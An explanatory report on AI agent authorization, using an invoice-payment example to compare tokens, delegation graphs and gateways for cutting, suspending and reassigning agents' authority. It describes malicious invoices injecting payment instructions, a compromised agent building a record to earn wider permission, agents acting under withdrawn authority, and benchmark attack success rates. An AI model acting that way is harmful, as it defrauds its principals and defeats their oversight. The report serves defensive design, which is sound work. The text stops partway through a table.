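# Revoking and reassigning the authority of AI agents when risk signals change

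## What it means to delegate authority to an AI agent and take it back

Delegating authority to an AI agent means permitting it to act on someone's behalf within stated limits. An AI agent is a program that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. In most current systems, it is a large language model with access to software tools. It may read files, query databases, send messages or move money. Agents also hand parts of their work to other agents, along with some of the permission to do it. Any of these permissions can turn out to be a mistake while the work is running. Someone then has to narrow the permission, withdraw it or give it to another party, preferably without stopping the work that is still sound.

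An AI agent may be able to do things it isn't authorized to do. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu point out that human delegates rely on professional norms and personal accountability to separate what they can do from what they may do. Software separates the two only where someone has built a check. Usually, the agent carries a token, a signed digital credential that shows what its holder may do. It presents the token to a gateway, a checkpoint in front of a tool or service that allows or refuses each request. An allowed request produces an effect, which is a change in the outside world such as a payment or a deleted file. But a token might permit an agent to pay invoices and omit the conditions the agent's owner had in mind, so the agent can comply with its token and still do something the owner didn't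 intend.

### A day of invoices

A finance manager, M, delegates the payment of supplier invoices to a planning agent, P. P may pay invoices for one day, up to $50,000 in total. P delegates reading the invoices to agent R and making the payments to agent Q. Q delegates to agent V the task of checking that a supplier is genuine before Q pays. The legal department, L, also authorises V to do legal work for L. V uses a helper agent, W.

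| Link | What the link passes on |
|---|---|
| M to P | Paying invoices for one day, up to $50,000 in total |
| P to R | Reading the invoices |
| P to Q | Making the payments |
| Q to V | Checking suppliers |
| L to V | The legal department's own work |
| V to W | Helping V |

Every party in the table is a principal, meaning a person, organisation or agent that can hold or grant authority. M and L are root principals, because the authority starts with them. Each row is a delegation link. A delegation chain is a sequence of links from a root principal to the agent that acts, such as M to P to Q to V. V has two grantors, so the six links form a graph.

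Under a rule called attenuation, each link may pass on equal or less authority, but never more. P can let Q spend $50,000 or $5,000, but not $60,000. R has only the right to read, so it cannot give anyone else the power to pay.

### How a sound grant becomes unsound

M's grant can be reasonable at nine in the morning and unsafe by eleven, even if nobody changes its wording. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) attribute this to the way agents work. M states a goal, P decides the steps as it goes, and the permissions it needs depend on those steps. To process the invoices on the company's own machines, P needs access to the files. To send them to an outside analysis service, it also needs permission to disclose them. M cannot know at nine which option P will choose, so the grant has to be broad enough for P to work out the steps,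 which also gives P room to make mistakes.

Agents can also be misdirected by what they read. An invoice is evidence of what the company owes, but a language model receives it as text, much as it receives M's instructions. If the invoice includes a request for payment to a new account, Q may follow it, even though the person who wrote it has no authority over the company's money. Zhou and Zhang propose that the system record which decisions each source may influence. The system could use a trusted directory to determine which account belongs to a supplier that the grant already covers. Only M, or someone M has appointed for the purpose, could add a new supplier.

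Agents working in parallel can together exceed a grant even when each stays within its own allowance. Suppose P takes on a second payment agent and allows each agent $50,000. Attenuation holds on every link, but together the agents can spend $100,000. Zhou and Zhang describe the same fault with a permit to buy one item, which two purchasing agents each use once. A single agent can also overspend if the bank is slow to answer, Q repeats the order, and both payments go through. A gateway that inspects one token at a time will miss this overspending, so it needs a shared record of how much of the grant the agents have already used or reserved.

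Bucci and Lu argue for checking an agent's authority when it acts, because authority confirmed at the start of a session may have lapsed by then. They concede that a gap remains, since a revocation can arrive just as a payment goes out. The revocation delay measures this gap as the time from the first sign of trouble to the last effect produced under the withdrawn authority. The first sign is often a risk signal, an observation suggesting that an agent or its surroundings have become less safe, such as three suppliers changing their bank details on one morning. Some systems compute a risk score from such signals and use it to decide how much authority an agent keeps.

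### The delegated limit and the current permissions

M's $50,000 is a delegated limit, the most the grant ever allows P to do. An agent's current permissions are the part of that limit it may use now, and they can be much smaller than the limit itself.

Suppose Q has paid $18,000 by eleven o'clock, leaving $32,000, and the three changes of bank details are then discovered. The company's system restricts Q to payments below $1,000, but the delegated limit stays the same. Once a clerk has confirmed the new details by telephone, Q can use the remaining $32,000 again without a new grant from M.

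*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) formalizes this distinction. A grant sets a ceiling on the agent's authority and an initial "active lease" at or below it. Evidence about the agent's conduct can raise the lease as far as the ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling, because an agent may be able to manufacture the evidence. A compromised Q could make forty small, correct payments to earn permission for a large one, but it could gain at most what M had already agreed to risk. The ceiling therefore has to hold against an attacker, while the lease only has to keep authority away from an agent that would mishandle it.

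The scheme disadvantages honest agents too. An agent can build its record only with the authority it currently holds. If Q is only allowed to draft payments, it cannot show that it makes them safely, and it may never reach the ceiling.

### Narrowing, suspension, revocation and reassignment

In ordinary speech "revoking" an agent's authority can mean any of four changes, and they differ in what survives them.

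Narrowing removes part of an agent's current permissions, as the cut to payments below $1,000 did. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists other things a designer can restrict besides the sum of money, including the actions an agent may take, its degree of autonomy, its right to delegate further and the cases in which it may act without human approval. In the paper's example, a trading agent may still analyse and recommend but may no longer execute trades on its own.

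Suspension temporarily removes the current permissions. Q stops paying, but the link from P to Q stays in place, so lifting the suspension requires no new grant. Suspension is therefore a natural first response to an alarm that may prove false.

Revocation withdraws a delegation link or a token, and only a new grant can undo it. If P revokes its link to Q, Q can no longer pay, and V loses the authority that came through Q but keeps the authority it has from L. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) states the general rule for companies in which either grantor's permission is enough: revoking a link removes exactly those agents whose every path from a root principal ran through it. V still has a path through L, so V and W both remain. A company that required the consent of both Q and L would need a different rule.

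Although V survives, it may not be allowed to finish the supplier check it began for Q. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, warn that a shared agent can disguise its use of withdrawn authority by continuing the work in its other grantor's name. Under their protocol, work may continue only if the system explicitly moves it to a current grant that is sufficient without the withdrawn one. L authorised legal work, so V has no authority to finish the check unless that work includes checking M's suppliers.

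Reassignment gives a task, and the authority for it, to a different agent or to a human. The recipient may be a human monitor, a person whose job is to watch agents and who can approve, stop or take over their work. Issuing a new token is easy, but whoever replaces Q also has to learn which invoices Q paid and which orders the bank hasn't answered yet. Otherwise, some suppliers will be paid twice.

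Operators can also mistake other events for a revocation. Zhu and Wang describe a controller that receives confirmation that a task was cancelled, revokes the starting token and sees the local process exit. But a queue had already accepted a message, and a remote worker can still act on it. In the invoice example, the bank still has Q's payment order after Q is gone.

### Where the ideas come from

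The vocabulary dates from when many people began to share one computer. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and revoking as taking away a principal's access. They also noted that it is difficult to withdraw access to a file while somebody is using it, because letting the user finish may expose sensitive data and stopping the user at once may severely disrupt the work.

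A year later, *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) worked out how to revoke privileges passed along a chain of users. In System R, an IBM database, the creator of a table could give another user a privilege and the option to grant it to others. Griffiths and Wade required that revoking a grant leave the permission records as if the grant had never occurred. If A grants access to X, X grants it to Y, and A then revokes X's access, Y loses access too, unless Y also holds it through an independent grant. This rule can restore permission records, but it can't undo actions already taken, such as a payment Q made to a supplier at ten o'clock.

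*An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a form of revocation that does not cascade, so the grants that the affected user had made to others remain in place. A company that wanted to replace P but keep Q working would need something similar.

Risk became part of access control separately, through work on handling government secrets. In 2004 the Jason Group called for replacing each document's fixed level with a system based on the chance that a given transaction will be compromised (The Washington Times, 2004). Showing a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy, but the existing rules did not account for that difference. McGraw (2009), in *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, presented a fuller scheme at the US National Security Agency. The concept paper *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*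 describes a system that estimates the risk of a request in real time, based on the person, the equipment, the surroundings and the information itself, and compares it with policy. If the risk is too high, the policy may still allow access for an urgent operational need, such as when troops under fire need intelligence.

Risk-based access control changes in two ways when the requester is an AI agent. First, an agent can score well on established measures of risk just after reading a malicious invoice. *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control* (RAdAC), a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists three such measures, which are login strength, connection security and the user's location. Second, RAdAC could widen access as well as restrict it, whereas *AIRGuard* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, uses its risk estimate only to tighten enforcement. A low estimate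 never permits an action that the task or policy did not already cover.

### The "Intelligent AI Delegation" framework

A February 2026 proposal from Google DeepMind combines the two lines of thought. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a continuing series of decisions about who does a task, and with what authority and responsibility. Under this proposal, a delegator should be able to switch agents in the middle of a task. The reason may be external, such as a client changing the specification, a service failing or a security system reporting a harmful act. It may also lie with the agent itself, such as slow work, an overrun budget, a failed check or a failure to respond.

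The delegator's response depends mainly on whether the harm is reversible. If it is, the delegator may automatically reassign the subtask. Failure in an irreversible and critical task requires immediate termination or escalation to a human. Tomašev and colleagues also foresee tasks passing back and forth between two barely qualified agents, and suggest cooling-off periods and rising fees for repeated reassignment.

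In the framework proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, permissions adapt to risk. An agent may hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, it would receive access only when needed and only for the length of the task, with human approval first where appropriate. An agent that delegates further must pass on narrower permissions than its own. The framework also includes "circuit breakers" that immediately invalidate the active tokens across the delegation chain if an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or a detector flags suspicious behaviour.

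Tomašev and colleagues ran no experiments with this framework, and they offer their suggested extensions to existing protocols as illustrations. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) describes the proposal as comprehensive but without formal bounds or theorems. *AESP* (2026), which maps the framework's requirements onto a payment protocol for agents, notes that the framework leaves implementation open. In the invoice example, if a detector flags Q, a circuit breaker that invalidates every token downstream also stops V's unrelated work for the legal department. To spare that work, the circuit breaker would need a record of who authorised V for what. The framework also doesn't specify how far a score must fall, or how quickly "immediately" has to be when tokens are in use at several companies.

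An organisation in M's position therefore has a series of tasks, each relying on those before it. It must build the chain so that it can be cut later, and assign the powers to suspend, revoke, reassign and restore authority. It must decide which risk signals trigger a change of authority, trace which agents the change affects, and enforce it at the gateways before more money leaves. Then it must settle the payments already under way, hand the remaining invoices to a person or another agent, and account for who was responsible at each point.

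## Building a delegation chain that can be cut later

M can remove Q at eleven o'clock without stopping R only if Q was given its own authority at nine. If all the agents share one login or one broad token, M cannot revoke Q's access without revoking the others' too. Whoever sets up the chain therefore determines which agents can later be removed individually.

### A separate identity for every agent

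The quickest way to let P act for M is to give it M's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a proposed internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues from 2020, calls this kind of arrangement impersonation, because the service that receives a request cannot tell P from M. Under delegation, P keeps its own identity and the token names both M and P.

The standard extends OAuth, a widely used protocol that lets a person give one application access to their account at another without sharing the password. OAuth was designed for cases where a person is present to consent and delegation goes only one step. According to *AI Identity* (2026), developers who apply it to agents unchanged end up replaying the user's token or issuing broad API keys, which are long-lived secrets that admit any program presenting them. Either way, the company can no longer tell who acted or remove a single agent. If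 P, Q and R all sign in as M, the company can stop one of them only by changing M's password, which also stops the other two and logs M out.

Agents that work in a web browser can have the same weakness. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, criticised OpenAI's browser agent Operator for storing the user's logins as cookies, which made it harder for the user to revoke access or to audit what the agent had done. They propose that M sign in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for users, and register P there. Three tokens then describe the arrangement:

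- The user's ID token identifies M, as in any ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies P and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which M signs, authorises P to act for M. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each. It also sets conditions, such as an expiry time or an address where a service can ask whether M has revoked it.

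Because the delegation has a token to itself, M can withdraw it and leave both M's login and P's identity intact.

South and colleagues would also let M write the limits in plain language, which a language model would translate into structured permissions for M to approve. They acknowledge that the translation may be unreliable and gives attackers another target, and that a central identity provider requires repeated sign-ins and concentrates private information.

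### The tokens for M, P and Q

In a token exchange, an authorization server (the service that issues tokens) takes existing tokens and returns a new one. P submits M's token and a token proving P's identity, and the server issues a token with M as the subject and P as the actor. To bring in Q, P submits this new token with Q's identity token. M's token can name P in its `may_act` field, which lets the server refuse any other agent that asks to act for M.

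The company could fill in the tokens like this:

| Field | M's token | P's token | Q's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | M | M | M |
| Actor (`act`) | None | P | Q, with P nested inside |
| Intended recipients (`aud`) | Authorization server | Authorization server, invoice system | Authorization server, payment gateway |
| Permissions (`scope`) | Read invoices, pay them, check suppliers | Read invoices, pay them, check suppliers | Pay invoices, check suppliers |
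| Expiry (`exp`) | 18:00 | 18:00 | 13:00 |
| Spending limit | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Further delegations allowed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Holder's key | M's | P's | Q's |
| Grant number | G1 | G2 | G3 |
| Parent grant | None | G1 | G2 |

Q is permitted to check suppliers because, under attenuation, it could not otherwise pass that task to V. The count of further delegations allows P to appoint Q and Q to appoint V, but V cannot pass M's authority on to W. L's grant still allows W to help V with the legal department's work.

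Rows with a short name in brackets use fields that already exist in standard tokens. The company needs its own conventions or an additional specification for the other rows.

### What the record of earlier actors proves

Inside Q's token, the actor record looks like this:

```
"sub": "M",
"act": { "sub": "Q", "act": { "sub": "P" } }
```

The outermost actor, Q, is the one acting now, and P came before it. Jones and colleagues tell services to base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. They describe the earlier actors as informational. A gateway that follows the standard will therefore accept Q's token even if M dismissed P ten minutes ago.

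The nested record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the authorization server signs the token and P does not. The record proves only that the server named P as an earlier actor. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no common rules for building, extending or checking the record over several exchanges, so each company has to invent its own. In the stronger version of the paper's proposal, each agent signs a proof of its own step, and every new token includes a running commitment to the steps so far. An auditor could then check P's part without relying on the server. The proposal also lets a company hide earlier actors from outside services, but a bank that sees only Q cannot refuse a payment because P was involved.

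The standard leaves a larger gap for revocation. Exchanging one token for another creates no lasting link between them, so cancelling P's token leaves Q's valid unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on. The server can also issue a refresh token, which lets an agent obtain new tokens after the original credential has expired. This widens the gap further, so a company that wants to be able to cut the chain has good reason not to issue one.

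The last two rows of the table supply the missing connection. If the server records G2 as the parent of G3, an operator who revokes G2 can find everything that came from it. The company has to keep this record itself. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a proposal to combine existing standards, notes that no standard defines a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what operation and through which chain.

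### Limits that tighten at each link

OAuth token exchange lets the server issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common sign-in protocol, would require attenuation at each step and validation of the entire chain.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives an exact rule for the narrowing. A scope S has four parts: the resources R an agent may touch, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X it may not perform. The agent's new scope combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the agent's own role:

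S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When agent P delegates to agent Q, Q gets only the permissions that both agents' scopes contain, and it is bound by the prohibitions in either. If Q's role as a payment agent normally includes editing supplier records but P has no permission to edit them, Q can't edit them under this delegation. The server or gateway applies these rules, so a compromised P cannot skip them.

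An agent in Muruaga's design also inherits the record of what the chain has already spent. Muruaga proves that, with both rules in force, the resources an agent can affect never increase from one link to the next. The proof covers only a single line of delegation, so if P appoints two payment agents side by side, the company still needs the shared spending record that Zhou and Zhang recommend.

This scheme is awkward for temporary cuts because Muruaga makes narrowing irreversible within a session, meaning one run of a task. If the company wrote the eleven o'clock restriction to payments below $1,000 into Q's scope, the clerk's phone call could not lift it without a new session. The delegated limit therefore fits better in the token, and the current permissions belong in a record that the gateway reads and an operator can narrow or widen.

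**Binding a token to its holder.** The plain tokens in Jones and colleagues' examples are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. If Q's token leaks into a log file, an intruder can use it at the payment gateway, and the gateway will record Q as the actor. *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) would tie each token to its holder by requiring the agent to prove that it holds a secret key when it presents the token. P's token needs this protection as much as Q's does, because issuing a narrower token to Q does not cancel P's broader one, and Q could use P's token if it obtained a copy.

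Each token should expire no later than its parent, or Q could keep paying after M's one-day grant ended. The examples in Jones and colleagues' standard include a one-minute token and a one-hour token. A forgotten or unreachable agent stays active until its token expires, so a shorter lifetime stops it sooner, but it also sends agents back to the server more often.

A limit on delegation depth restricts how many times authority can be passed on from the person who gave it. It also leaves an operator fewer agents to trace after a revocation and offers some protection against loops. *OpenID Connect for Agents* makes this limit optional, while Muruaga includes one in every session's budget.

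### Tokens that an agent can narrow by itself

In token exchange, P has to contact the authorization server whenever it appoints another agent. A macaroon is a token that P can narrow without contacting anyone. The issuer uses a secret key k to compute a keyed checksum of the token's identifier, s₀ = HMAC(k, id). To restrict the token, P appends a condition c₁, such as "payments below $5,000 only", and replaces the checksum with s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). Q receives the condition and s₁ but never sees s₀. Q can append further conditions in the same way but cannot remove c₁, because nobody can compute s₀ from s₁. The gateway knows k, so it can recompute the final checksum and compare it with the one in the token.

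Asor (2026), in *Agent Delegation Chain*, objects that every gateway able to check a macaroon also holds the key that creates one. An intruder who takes over a single gateway could issue new authority after M had revoked the old. A valid checksum also doesn't mean that P chose sensible conditions. CAPMAS, a macaroon-based system that Zhou and Zhang review, selects each agent's permissions by how well their meaning matches the task. If the selection is too broad, the macaroon will still grant the excess permissions.

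Signed delegation links avoid the shared secret. In *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the server issues a first token tied to P's key. P uses that key to sign another token tied to Q's key, and the payment service checks the tokens in order. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) adds limits on the arguments an agent may give each tool, so P could restrict Q's payment tool to certain amounts. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) adapts signed links to chains that cross organisations. It requires the service to check every link, because the last one can look valid even when an earlier one grants more authority than its parent allowed. A September revision of Asor's proposal, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (2026), is meant to let any gateway check every link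 offline, back to a root it trusts.

Offline delegation makes the parent register harder to keep. When P signs a token for Q, the authorization server gets no record of it. Any gateway that receives Q's chain can see its parentage, but an operator has no list of all P's delegates. The company can require P to report each grant, but this sacrifices some of the independence from the server that made the design attractive.

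None of these signed-link designs is a standard. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and a draft lapses after six months at most unless its authors renew it. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation, and reports that the IETF's OAuth group added agents acting for users to its remit in June 2026. These seven were current on 5 December 2026:

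| Individual draft | What it would add | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Proof of each actor's step | 17 December 2026 |
| Niyikiza | Offline narrowing of tools and their arguments | 17 December 2026 |
| Li and colleagues | Key-bound tokens that holders can pass on | 25 January 2027 |
| *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* | A combined profile of existing standards | 29 January 2027 |
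| Kumar | Human consent, holder-bound tokens and narrowing through token exchange | 3 March 2027 |
| Hassan | Narrowing across organisations | 4 March 2027 |
| Asor | Offline verification back to a trusted root | 7 March 2027 |

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is further along, though still a draft. The IETF's WIMSE working group adopted it, and a working-group draft has replaced the individual version. A company building a chain now can rely on token exchange, which is a published specification, but should expect the details of offline delegation to change.

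### Looking up authority in a live record

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue against storing delegated authority in tokens, because a token's contents stay fixed while the situation changes. They consider South and colleagues' proposal useful for transferring authority securely but say it doesn't address chains in which agents delegate to other agents. They propose instead to store each delegation as an entry in a central graph, which the gateway checks before every action.

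An entry can include limits on the delegated authority. Under conditional delegation, an agent may use its authority only while some condition holds. Ibrahim and Li's example is an email agent that may read an employee's mailbox only from inside the company's network. In temporal delegation, the condition is a time, such as M's one-day limit. Depth-bounded delegation allows at most K further links, so K = 0 forbids the agent to delegate. Ibrahim and Li also define full delegation, delegation limited to certain actions or resources, and group delegation, which needs approval from several principals.

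When Q tries to make a payment, the gateway checks the graph and allows the payment only if a valid path leads to Q from a person who may make it and Q has an active session in the right part of the organisation. If an operator deletes the link from P to Q and no other path exists, the next check fails. Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent can pass a check only if such a person, path and session exist. The proof covers the decision itself, so it protects the company only where every action goes through a checkpoint.

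Ibrahim and Li measured the added delay on synthetic models of Google Drive and Slack, running on one computer. In the largest Drive model, with about 767,000 existing entries, adding agents and delegations raised the median check from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The mean more than doubled because a minority of checks became much slower. The test chains extended at most two links beyond the first agent. They also assume a central system that every agent can reach and every party trusts. M's company could provide such a system for its own agents, but probably not for the bank's.

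### What it takes to remove Q alone

Suppose that M wants Q to stop at eleven while P and R carry on. The effort depends on how Q holds its authority:

| Q's authority | How M removes Q alone | Cost of the design |
|---|---|---|
| M's password or a shared API key | M cannot; a new password or key stops every agent using the old one | M must supply the remaining agents with new credentials |
| A self-contained token from the server | Wait until 13:00, or tell every gateway to refuse G3 | Q can keep paying at any gateway that misses the notice |
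| A macaroon or signed link made by P | Find out which token P made, then do the same | The server may have no record of the token |
| An entry in a central graph | Delete the entry | Gateways depend on the graph for every decision |

A company can mix these designs according to how much harm a mistake would do. R could read invoices with a self-contained token, since a few extra minutes of reading does little harm, while the payment gateway looks up Q's grant before every transfer. The company must also decide what the gateway does when that lookup fails. Letting payments through would allow an attacker to defeat a revocation by disabling the record, but refusing them means that an ordinary outage stops payments. In Muruaga's design, the gateway denies any action when it cannot reach the store that holds its evidence.

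### Permissions that are harmful together

A chain can satisfy every rule so far and still permit theft. Suppose P lets one agent update suppliers' bank details and another pay suppliers. Each permission is ordinary, but a malicious invoice that influences both agents can lead the first to change an account number and the second to send money to it. Muruaga gives the example of an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email, which lets it leak the documents without any single action exceeding its authority. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes similar leaks in which one agent reads a sensitive value and a later one writes it somewhere it shouldn't go, though neither agent is malicious.

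Muruaga's remedy is the fourth part of the scope, the list X of forbidden combinations. The gateway keeps a history of the types of action in the session and checks each new request against it. For example, it refuses an external email after an agent has read a confidential document. An attacker might avoid every forbidden pair by copying the document to an intermediate file and sending it by an internal route, so the system can also forbid longer sequences. Muruaga proves that no permitted series of actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list covers every such outcome and stays fixed during the session, and if the gateway decides requests one at a time. If it decided two requests at once, it could check both against an empty history and allow a forbidden pair.

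The tests assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. In four simulated workplaces from a benchmark called AgentDojo, the test program inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one. Attempts to leak data or money succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases without Muruaga's checks, depending on the workplace, and in none with them. In the banking workplace, which is the closest to M's situation, the success rate of malicious transfers fell from 75 per cent to zero. The rate for malicious changes to scheduled payments fell only from 87.5 to 12.5 per cent, because in some cases the user's own task called for the same type of action.

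On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the full list of forbidden combinations blocked all 544 attempts at data theft, but removing a single pair let 39.9 per cent of them through. Attacks that needed only one permitted action still succeeded in 60.4 per cent of cases, since there was no combination to forbid. In a separate comparison, Progent, which checks individual tool calls against hand-written rules, also stopped every AgentDojo attack while agents completed about as much legitimate work. These benchmarks are therefore stronger evidence for checking actions outside the model than for lists of forbidden combinations in particular. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on aggregation as one of the two main unresolved gaps.

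The checks also blocked useful work. In the banking tests, the agent completed 68.8 per cent of its legitimate tasks without the checks, 58.8 per cent when a simulated human approved the actions that needed approval, and 50.0 per cent when the system refused those actions.

The history of actions also ends with the session. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent that read data in one session and sent it in another was not blocked, and Muruaga leaves tracking across sessions to future work. If M's company revokes Q and starts a replacement in a new session, the gateway loses its record of what Q has done, and the replacement can complete a combination of actions that Q could not. To prevent this, the company would have to attach the history to M's original grant, G1, so that the history outlasts any agent working under that grant.

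## Deciding who may suspend, revoke, reassign or restore authority

With a grant number for every link, a gateway can refuse Q's token as soon as someone orders it to, but the company still has to decide who may give that order. Suppose the three changes of bank details are discovered at eleven o'clock, while M is on a plane. P could withdraw its grant to Q, the engineers could block Q at the gateway, and the bank could refuse the payments. A clerk or a monitoring program could also intervene. Each has different information and could misuse the power in a different way.

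### What each party knows and could abuse

M, the root principal, knows what the payments are for and how much loss the company will accept. But M sees few individual payments and may not hear of a problem until Q has made dozens more. M could also misuse the power to restore, for example by restarting Q over a clerk's objections to meet a deadline.

P has the record of what it asked Q to do, and it can withdraw the grant in a fraction of a second. Letting P reassign authority is more dangerous than letting it revoke authority. If a malicious invoice has misled P and Q refuses to pay it, P could pass the invoice to one payment agent after another until one pays. M can prevent this by naming in advance the agents P may choose from. P also shouldn't control the rules that restrict it. Under *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, the parts of a system that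 propose an agent's actions or adapt its behaviour may not rewrite the policy or the record of the agent's authority on their own.

The operator is the team that runs the authorization server and the gateways. It can see every token and stop every agent, but it can't tell from a log whether a supplier has really changed banks. An engineer who can edit the grant register could also restore Q or appoint another agent without M's approval. The company can reduce that risk by recording the operator's changes and requiring a second person for any change that adds authority.

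Switching off one machine may not be enough to contain a compromised agent. Participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents noted that such an agent can reach several tools and connected services. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop report lists credential revocation and containment based on an agent's authorization among the areas that need more attention.

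The bank, which owns the payment service, may notice that several of its customers have started paying the same new account. M's company cannot see this pattern. The bank can also still refuse an order after Q has sent it. Resource owners such as the bank also bear some of the harm. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that official US guidance leaves the victims of rogue agents exposed.

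However, a bank with an unrestricted veto could use it for commercial advantage. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models the problem with a user, an agent provider and a platform, which all invest before they bargain over the gains. Each party's share depends on what it adds to the possible coalitions. If the platform can block the agent at will, the user and the provider can achieve little without it. Once they have adapted their work to the platform, it can demand better terms, and because they foresee this, they invest less. Giving the user full control weakens this threat but leaves the provider with too little reason to prevent harm to the platform or to third parties.

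Zhang and Xu propose that a platform must admit agents that meet a verifiable standard and may refuse the rest. In their simulations, this rule does better than either extreme. The simulations use assumed values and don't estimate any real dispute. For M's company, the model supports letting the bank block payments through its own service for stated reasons, but not letting it control Q's other work.

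A clerk who watches the agents can telephone a supplier to confirm whether its bank details have changed, but this may take several minutes, in which Q can make many payments. The power to restore Q also makes the clerk a target for bribery or deception. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, since this may be a sign of compromised oversight.

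An automated monitor can examine every request and react before a payment goes out. It can detect that three suppliers changed their details on the same morning, but it cannot determine whether the suppliers intended the changes. Anyone who learns what triggers the monitor can trigger it deliberately.

IMDA also suggests using agents to monitor other agents. V could monitor Q because it already checks suppliers, but an invoice that misleads Q may mislead V too. If V could suspend Q and then take over its work, a compromised V could gain the power to pay. V needs only the power to withhold its confirmation of a supplier and to ask the clerk to look at Q.

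### When the grantor cannot withdraw the grant

M's plane will land, but some grantors are gone for longer. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, another draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, treat this as a general weakness of delegation. Their model assumes that the equipment works as designed, and asks how an agent's request can pass every check after the reason for the grant has gone. They find five kinds of failure:

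- **Bounds:** the grant is broader than the task, or grows as agents pass it on.
- **Attestation:** the records don't connect an action to the authority behind it.
- **Enforcement:** the system checks permission when a session starts and not when the agent acts.
- **Authentication:** an attacker has taken over the agent's identity, or the system confirms who the agent is without asking whether it should still be acting.
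- **Interpretation:** the agent carries out a valid instruction in a way that defeats its purpose.

Time makes all five worse. A time-of-check to time-of-use fault occurs when something changes between a program's check and the step that relies on it. Bucci and colleagues apply the idea to delegation, where the authority that a system checked when it issued the credential may no longer exist when the agent acts. Suppose the company cancels the day's payment run at noon and nobody tells the gateways. Q's token is valid until 13:00, so Q can keep paying for another hour, an example of what Bucci and colleagues call "ghost execution". Renewing the token would let the unauthorised payments continue for longer, because a renewal confirms only that the credential is in order.

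Like Bucci and Lu, they want the gateway to check authority when the agent acts, but they would also have it check on the person who made the grant. "Subject agency state" is their term for how far that person can still authorise, redirect, revoke or confirm what the agent is doing. It has five values:

| State | In M's case | Who directs the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | M is at work | M, who can give new instructions |
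| Temporarily unavailable | M is on a two-hour flight | Nobody new; M's earlier instructions stand |
| Impaired | M is ill and sending confused messages | Nobody new; the agents do only what M authorised in advance for this state |
| Unresponsive | Nobody can reach M | A person M named in advance |
| Permanently incapacitated | A qualified person has found that M will not recover | A person with legal authority, who follows M's earlier wishes |

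A company can appoint another finance manager, so the last row matters most to private individuals. Someone whose agent pays the household bills may need a durable power of attorney, a legal document that lets a chosen person act after the signer loses capacity. But a gateway can't determine from the document when to start accepting that person's instructions. Bucci and colleagues would infer the loss of capacity from signs such as the grantor's presence, responses and usual behaviour. They leave open who has the authority to make that finding.

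That gap is serious because a wrong finding changes who holds authority. A system that mistakenly classed M as impaired would ignore M's instructions while M was trying to stop Q. A thief who blocked M's phone could make M appear unresponsive and so choose when the deputy took over. The company could limit the first danger by accepting M's orders to suspend whatever state the system has assigned to M, and holding back only orders that add authority.

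Dismissal is a different problem because M can still give orders but no longer has the right to. Disabling M's login does not invalidate the tokens that name M as their subject, and P's token lasts until 18:00. Bucci and Lu note that a person may hold authority through a role, so the company can attach the grant to the post of finance manager. When the personnel system records the dismissal, the gateways suspend the grant until M's successor confirms or revokes it.

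An agent that made a grant can disappear too. If P crashes, M must be able to revoke the link from P to Q directly. If only the party that made a grant could revoke it, Q would keep running with nobody able to remove it.

### A division of powers for the invoice agents

M's company could divide the powers as shown below. Restoring authority means lifting a suspension or, after a revocation, making a new grant.

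| Party | Suspend | Revoke | Reassign | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
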